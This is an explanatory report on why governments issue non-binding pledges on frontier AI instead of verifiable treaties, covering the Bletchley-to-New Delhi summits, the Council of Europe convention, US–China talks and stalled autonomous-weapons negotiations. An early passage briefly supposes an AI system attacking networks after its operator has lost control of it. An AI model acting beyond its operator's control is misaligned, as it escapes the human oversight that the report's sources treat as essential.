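# Why states make voluntary commitments on frontier AI and resist verifiable treaties

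## What separates a voluntary commitment from a verifiable treaty?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems using very large amounts of compute, the processing that goes into training or running a model. Regulators often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Governments have issued many declarations and pledges about frontier AI since 2023, but the leading AI states have accepted no treaty that would both limit what they may build and let other states check that they comply.

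Governments have reasons to care what happens in other countries' data centres. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can run the model abroad. A system that finds software flaws can attack networks anywhere, whether its operator is directing it or has lost control of it. Governments also compete for military and economic advantage. One that suspects a rival is pulling ahead has a reason to speed up its own programme, and one that would prefer to slow down may do so only if it believes the rival is slowing too. A promise of restraint therefore means little to other states unless they can rely on it. They may have grounds to do so if the promise is legally binding or if they have evidence of what the promising state is actually doing.

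Treaties are also voluntary, since no state has to join one. They differ from non-binding commitments (often called political commitments) in what happens when a government abandons them. Abandoning a political commitment breaks a promise and may damage the government's reputation, but a government that abandons a treaty obligation breaks international law unless it follows the treaty's own exit terms.

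### What makes a text a treaty

The standard definition of a treaty, "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the Dutch government publishes as *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht* (1969). An agreement's title doesn't determine whether it is a treaty, so an exchange of notes can qualify while a solemn charter may not. The encyclopaedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lists 118 ratifications by February 2026, not including the United States.

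Most of the difficulty in applying the definition lies in its last words, because whether international law governs a text depends on what its parties intended, and they do not always say. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) lists the evidence lawyers use when the text does not state that intention: the context of the agreement, its negotiating history, the nature of the commitments and the form. Wording is part of this evidence. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, uses the language of obligation when it provides that a mission's archives "shall be inviolable". Drafters who want a political commitment tend to write "will", "intend to" or "should", and to call the signatories "participants" rather than "parties". These are drafting conventions, and no single verb is decisive. Provisions for ratification, entry into force and registration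 with the United Nations also count. The states that concluded the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, showed that they did not intend a treaty by specifying that it could not be registered with the UN as one.

Abbott and colleagues write that significant agreements between states count as binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. A government that wants a non-binding text therefore has to make some effort to get one, and when a declaration on AI contains no "shall", that is unlikely to be an oversight.

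The word "shall" doesn't guarantee much either. The articles of the International Monetary Fund oblige members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. The UN climate convention requires parties to act on greenhouse gases after considering their own national priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

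Even so, a binding agreement gives an injured state more options. It can claim a breach, demand reparation and retaliate proportionately by withholding what it owes in return. Under a non-binding text, it can complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether this difference greatly affects conduct when no strong court backs the agreement. But they observe that states take great care over whether their wording is binding, which suggests that governments believe it matters.

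### When a state binds itself alone

A state can also make a commitment unilaterally, which usually creates no legal obligation. A familiar example is a moratorium, in which a state declares that it is suspending an activity but can resume it when it chooses. However, a dispute over radioactive fallout led to an exception in which a unilateral commitment was legally binding.

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and never appeared. In June the Court ordered France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory, but both countries reported further tests later that year and in 1974.

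In 1974, though, French officials began to announce that atmospheric testing would end. The ICJ's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) records how the wording of their statements changed. On 8 June the president's office declared that France would be "in a position" to move underground after the summer's tests. Two days later a note to New Zealand described the coming atmospheric tests as the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July the president told a press conference that he had made it clear this round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed when someone remarked that he had left out "in the normal course of events".

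Australia's Attorney-General told his Senate in September that the French foreign minister's version fell far short of an undertaking and gave Australia no legal protection. In December the Court disagreed, holding that a public declaration made with the intention of being bound creates a legal obligation. The declaration can be spoken, and no other state has to accept it, answer it or give anything in return. The Court based this on good faith. France had to assume that other states might take note of its statements and rely on them, so it could not claim "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

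It was odd that the Court found a binding promise, since France had never conceded that any rule of law required it to stop testing, and the state that stood to benefit had denied that any such promise existed. The Court then declared the dispute over without ruling on whether the tests were lawful. The ICJ's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* records a vote of nine to six. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the decision, suggests the Court may have been cautious because the nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them. If so, the doctrine was partly a way to avoid deciding a hard case, which is a reason not to apply it more broadly.

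Later practice has kept it narrow. The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), the work of the UN's expert body for codifying international law, distils the rule into ten principles. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their states by virtue of office; other officials need authority in their field. A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and any doubt about their scope counts in favour of the narrower reading. The state may not revoke the obligation arbitrarily, a test that turns on three things:

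- any terms in the declaration about revocation
- how far others have relied on it
- whether circumstances have fundamentally changed

The Commission also cites two 1986 judgments in which the ICJ found no legal undertaking in the declarations before it. It agrees with the non-nuclear states that doubted the legal weight of the April 1995 statements by the Security Council's five permanent members, saying that the content of those statements justified the doubt.

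Under these principles, a president might well bind his country by publicly announcing, without qualification, that it would train no model above a stated amount of compute. A communiqué in which leaders "recognise the importance" of safe AI would almost certainly not be binding.

The French undertaking did not provide for inspectors. Once the ICJ had found a commitment, it did not consider it its role to contemplate a breach, though it left the applicants free to return if the basis of the judgment no longer held. The applicants could manage without inspectors because nuclear explosions in the atmosphere are among the few activities that are easy to detect from abroad, since they scatter fallout that other countries can measure.

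### Binding, precise, checkable

Besides legal force, commitments differ in how precisely they specify what a government must do and in whether others can check if it complies.

Abbott and colleagues similarly divide legalisation into obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far a rule is legally binding. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts or international agencies, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes under it and perhaps make further rules. Each can vary independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property ranks high on all three. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of it was general and encouraged action rather than requiring it. The Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years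 later. Agenda 21, the environmental programme that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, was very detailed but not legally binding.

Precision matters more in rules between states than in domestic law. A domestic court can give meaning to a phrase like "due care" over years of cases, but between states there is often no such court, so governments interpret vague rules for themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty calls on its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", and it is hard to say when a party has failed to do so. Abbott and colleagues note that many treaty provisions are too general for anyone to assess compliance meaningfully. Inspectors also need something to measure, such as a ceiling on training compute, which a pledge to develop AI responsibly does not give them. However, a precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the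 example of a road where people normally drive at 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them more than a limit of 55.

Delegating authority over a treaty to an outside body is different from verifying that states comply with it. Abbott and colleagues class the US–Soviet arms control treaties as low on delegation because no outside body had authority over them. Yet under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites and reported to their own governments. Delegation also doesn't guarantee verification, since a court may have full authority to interpret a rule but no means of discovering what a state has been doing in secret.

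Verification means gathering and judging evidence, by means the parties accept, of whether a state is keeping a commitment. The most intrusive method is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the place where the regulated activity happens. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and exchanges of information, are weaker because they reduce misunderstanding without limiting what a state may build. Scholars of treaty design treat verification as separate from legal status, distinguishing an agreement's form, meaning whether it is legally binding, from its structure, meaning its arrangements for monitoring. How much the agreement demands is a third matter, since a declaration and a treaty can contain identical promises.

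Crossing legal force with verification gives four combinations, and states have used all of them.

| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | INF Treaty (1987) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
| **Not binding** | Stockholm Document (1986) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapon but has no inspectorate. In the Stockholm Document, the states of the Helsinki process made political commitments to announce large military exercises in advance and accept inspections of them. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both joined, set out shared concerns about frontier AI without creating legal duties or checks.

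The table places a voluntary pledge and a verifiable treaty at opposite corners, with two other arrangements between them. A government that refuses a verifiable treaty might still accept one of those two. The table leaves out some differences of degree. Verification can be thorough or token, and a binding treaty that is easy to leave may constrain a state less than its cell suggests.

### Strict law at home, a voluntary act abroad

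National legislation is hard to place in this scheme. Abbott and colleagues treat the statutes of developed legal systems as the typical form of hard law, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 meets that description. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Californian company that places such a model on the European market has to comply.

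The Act is a domestic commitment, however, and the EU owes the governments of the United States and China no duty to keep it. The EU could raise the threshold or repeal the whole law through its own legislative procedure, and neither government could claim a breach of international law based on the Act alone. The Act also gives them no right to send inspectors or to see what companies report to the Commission. It excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, where a rival would most want assurance.

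The EU is an imperfect example because its founding treaties oblige its 27 member states to apply its regulations. The AI Act therefore has force between those states, but it does not bind other countries.

The parties to a treaty must perform it in good faith even where their domestic law conflicts with it, so a legislature that repeals the implementing statute does not end the international obligation. To turn a domestic law into that kind of promise, a government would have to conclude an agreement with other states or declare publicly and specifically, as France did, that it intends to be bound. Without such a promise, foreign governments may still find the AI Act reassuring, because changing it takes a slow and public process, but they would be relying on European politics and would have no right of their own to invoke.

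## What have states promised about frontier AI, and what have they refused?

Governments that want more assurance than another country's legislation can give have had few options. Between November 2023 and early December 2026, states issued declarations at four AI summits, created two United Nations bodies and opened one regional treaty for signature. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks. Only the treaty is meant to create legal obligations between states, and it does not cover national defence. None of these texts lets one government inspect another's laboratories or data centres.

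| Instrument | Date | Endorsers | Legal form | Monitoring | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Non-binding | None | None among the countries attending |
| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; then 27 countries and the EU | Non-binding | None | China joined neither |
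| Council of Europe AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, the UK and the US | Treaty; not in force at the end of 2025 | Parties report to a conference of the parties | China took no part in drafting it |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60, including China, India and the EU | Non-binding | None | US and UK |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | UN General Assembly, without a vote | Assembly resolution; no limits on AI | Panel reviews research, not states' conduct | US and Paraguay voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 |
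| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, China and the UK | Non-binding | None | None among the leading AI states |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | US and China | Separate announcements by each government | None | US opposes any drift towards "global governance" |

Whether a text was legally binding is a poor predictor of whether governments refused it. The United States and Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024, then five months later declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which would have created no legal duty. A change of president explains much of the American shift, but Britain had the same government both times.

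### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments there agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify the risks together and to develop policies in their own countries, while recognising that their approaches might differ. They did not name any capability that a state would forgo or set a deadline for action.

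China's endorsement was the summit's main diplomatic achievement, but it covered only the general declaration. On the second day a smaller group of governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, backed a plan to test new models with the companies that build them.

The same division appeared in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU adopted a leaders' declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The next day, 27 countries and the EU said in a ministerial statement that they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning levels of capability that would be dangerous without safeguards. Such thresholds would have given a later agreement a precise reference point. Chinese representatives attended the ministers' session, but China did not sign.

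The most specific promises at Seoul came from companies. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, said they would publish safety frameworks and set their own risk thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No state committed to enforcing these promises, and the companies can change the thresholds they set.

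The French hosts of the February 2025 Paris summit widened its subject from safety to inclusion, sustainability and work. China, India and the EU were among the roughly sixty endorsers of the final statement. The United States declined to sign, and Vice-President JD Vance used the summit to warn against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain also declined, but a government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. By its own account, Britain refused because it wanted more from the text, which is evidence against the view that governments will sign any statement that demands nothing of them.

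A year later in New Delhi, the United States, China and Britain were among some ninety countries and organisations that endorsed the summit's declaration. It dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits, and it relied on voluntary frameworks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". The United States could still endorse the declaration because the text gave no international body authority over AI.

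More countries endorsed the summit declarations as the summits moved away from the dangers of frontier models. Fewer than thirty endorsed the Bletchley text, which was about catastrophic harm, while about three times as many endorsed the New Delhi text, which was mostly about spreading the technology. The change of hosts and subject may explain the increase equally well as reluctance to discuss risk, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much states have promised.

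### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025 and limited both to non-military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly asked them for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others to discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the forum's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

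The panel can describe what frontier systems do, but it has no authority to demand a company's records or judge whether a state has kept a promise. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other opposing vote. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence".

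The Biden administration was more willing to work through the UN. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which passed without a vote. That July, China sponsored another on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both governments used the Assembly to set out principles. The Trump administration objects to the UN having a standing role in AI, even without binding rules.

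### The Council of Europe convention

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* is the only treaty in the table. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. States outside Europe can join, and Canada and Japan signed in 2025.

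Signing the convention does not make a state a party to it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had not entered into force by the end of 2025.

The convention requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and have measures to assess and reduce risks. The convention does not cap training compute or prohibit building any class of model. A party could train the world's most capable system without breaching the convention, as long as it dealt properly with the risks to rights.

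Private companies build almost all frontier models, so the convention's treatment of them matters a great deal. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. This was a compromise, because the United States and some other non-European participants had resisted automatic coverage of the private sector. As a result, two parties to the convention can have quite different duties towards the same company.

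The security exceptions are broader still. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with other international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore give little reassurance to a rival government worried about a secret military project or an unreleased model.

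Each party to the convention must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must set up effective domestic oversight. The parties have not agreed to let foreign inspectors verify their reports. The convention is therefore binding but largely unverified, although its reporting duty goes further than the summit declarations do.

### Washington and Beijing agree to talk

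An agreement that constrained frontier AI worldwide would need both the United States and China. Reuters first reported their planned dialogue in July 2026. By September, frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection were set to top the agenda for President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to Asia Times (2026).

The two governments held a first round shortly before the visit. China's commerce ministry said it was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Officials responsible for tariffs and investment are therefore running the AI talks too. This gives AI a regular place on a busy agenda, but it also means that any trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks.

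After their summit of 23 to 25 September, the US and China each published their own account. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The seventh outcome in China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI", and adds that the two sides agree "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

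The wording is close enough to suggest that officials negotiated it together, but it contains very little. Stan points out that the White House did not define an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, and the channel carries only what each government chooses to send.

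The two governments then described the result differently. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Chinese officials were warmer about the process. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that they called the dialogue an "important pathway", and Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said China was willing to continue.

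### Bessent in New York, Trump in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of the technology. He also said they would have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

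Testing before release was a more specific subject than any in the September announcements. But in an exchange of best practices, each side can ignore the other's methods, and neither has to show anyone its test results. Bessent also tempered expectations, telling his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Nine days later Trump addressed the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him as saying that AI was "almost completely good", though it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and that the United States would not allow it to happen. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) carried nearly identical words from Agence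 France-Presse.

Taken literally, "any form" of international regulation includes a treaty with inspectors, a binding agreement without verification, and perhaps a non-binding code if Washington thought it was meant to control AI. The statement does not rule out talking to China, which Trump was doing that same day. He was speaking to a summit audience, and a negotiator could later argue that a narrow deal between two governments is not "globalist". But he said it publicly, in China, while his Treasury was preparing the next round of AI talks.

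At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent later said the presidents had also reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but that no written statement from the talks includes it. The two countries continued to compete. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reported that two Chinese ministries objected.

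It is unconfirmed whether the promised November exchange took place. UDN reported that both sides had set it for 27 November and that their teams were settling the agenda and participants. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption on his article still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Both sources show only that the exchange was scheduled, which is weaker evidence than an announced result. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was a separate event.

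### The plan for Miami

The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, will meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort that President Trump's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

The American hosts have cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks and made AI and other new technologies one of the summit's three main subjects, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. A White House official said before a preparatory meeting in September that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Stan observes that this is an argument about procedure. The United States was trying to prevent the creation of institutions that might write rules, rather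 than offering rules it preferred.

Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. The G20 cannot compel its members, so a sentence on AI in the Miami communiqué would be another political commitment. Officials could still cite it at home, which is presumably why Washington cares about the wording. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The board, which coordinates financial regulators, is roughly the type of international body Washington does not want for AI.

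### Four governments, abroad and at home

American officials have repeatedly said that the administration accepts diplomacy and bilateral contact but rejects any international authority over AI. The administration also signs multilateral texts when they serve its industrial policy. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan but not China, adopted the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, as Asianet Newsable reports.

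At home, the US federal government has preferred promises by companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on super intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Whoever receives the auditor's findings could partly check whether the companies comply, but China has no right to see those findings.

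American states have gone further. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). These laws bind the companies that matter most, but their legal future is uncertain. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

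China's official position is far more favourable to international institutions. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the government supported discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". It has since proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai. At a conference in the city in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, Asia Times reports. In November 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again called for countries to cooperate on governing AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

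None of this offers restraint or inspection. The 2023 initiative proposes testing AI systems according to their risk, but does not propose letting foreigners do the testing in China. It insists that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, and opposes "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". This is aimed at American export controls, but would apply equally to a slowdown that left China behind. Chinese domestic policy is to go faster. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Whatever it says about the UN, a government with those targets is unlikely to accept a general slowdown.

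Beijing does impose binding rules on companies. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI capable of influencing opinion to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and rules on AI services that imitate human companionship took effect in July 2026 (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). The state has wide powers to enforce these rules, but the rules deal mostly with what AI services show and do to users. They give other governments no evidence about how China's most capable models are trained.

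The EU is the most willing of the four to make binding rules. The official purpose of its AI Act is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. In Paris in 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, defended the Act on the ground that "safety is in the interest of business", but also promised to cut red tape. The EU has since done so, without needing any foreign government's consent. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028.

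Britain, which began the AI summits, has promised frontier AI legislation but has not passed any. In July 2024 the new government said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no such bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). For now the government relies on its AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models by agreement with their developers. The institute is one of the world's best-placed teams for testing frontier AI, but no law obliges companies to give it access.

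## What has happened in talks on military AI?

Most of the texts described so far leave out the armed forces, and governments discuss military AI elsewhere. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to the American account. That same week in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats were resisting a mandate to negotiate a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

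### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Almost everything public about the Shenzhen understanding comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November after returning from China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should be launched unless a human is involved.

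The version that requires human involvement in any military decision would mean a person has to take part each time a system picks a target. The version that requires it only for launching a major operation would hardly restrict autonomous weapons, because a commander could order an offensive and then leave drones to find and attack targets on their own.

The Chinese readout is different again. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control from the state news agency Xinhua. The remark covers civilian systems as well and does not mention weapons or military decisions. Xi was describing what the two countries should do. Xinhua reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026),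 but it attributed the sentence on AI to Xi alone.

Trump's description was looser than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought some limits on SI would be good, at a minimum. When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*). 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists the two countries' finance chiefs and top diplomats among the officials at the meeting, but no defence official.

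Neither Washington nor Beijing has published an agreed text on military AI. The only joint document from Shenzhen was a declaration by Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin, which all three governments released. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, lists its subjects as nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply even with this declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At the end of November, neither Washington nor Beijing had explained how the understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

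A treasury secretary's summary of a private conversation, given in two versions on television, falls well short of the clear and specific declaration that can bind a state, so the understanding is a political commitment at most. It could still become more definite, because both presidents command their armed forces and, CBS News reported, their governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Officials could add a sentence on AI to that memorandum, though neither side has said it plans to.

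### The pledges that came before

The two countries had already made a narrower promise with firmer wording. At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes these words from a White House statement and notes that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The promise included no provision for checks, and it was easy to make because no leader is likely to want a machine to have the final say over a nuclear launch. But it concerned a specific decision, and the two governments published matching accounts of it. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions, and only the American side has described its military content.

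In February 2023 the US State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states said that armed forces should review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the State Department had dropped that passage by November 2023. Each state judges for itself whether it is following the declaration.

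The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague that month. Sixty countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding statement there, according to Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat*. They said they would develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations. Researchers and human rights experts complained that the statement did not address AI-guided drones. Israel attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

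Support then fell. About sixty countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second full summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of twenty principles, and both the United States and China declined. The principles were still voluntary, but they covered testing, risk assessment and chains of command in more detail than the Hague statement had. Worsening relations between the United States and its allies may also have reduced support. The United States later argued in Geneva that voluntary rules were better than binding ones, even though it had declined to endorse these voluntary principles.

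### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

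Treaty supporters had a majority when the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). An expert group had just finished a report on what an agreement might contain. The report describes the weapons concerned and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on cuts, and the group removed references to the design and development of weapons and to whether their behaviour is predictable, explainable and traceable. An outsider would need to examine these properties, among other things, to judge whether a person really controls a weapon.

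Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Delegates then spent much of the week in closed sessions, arguing about the wording of the mandate. The most detailed account, which gives the successive drafts, is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

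| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
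| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed him to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The conference's Swiss president said more diplomatically that "some delegations" had objected to the word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

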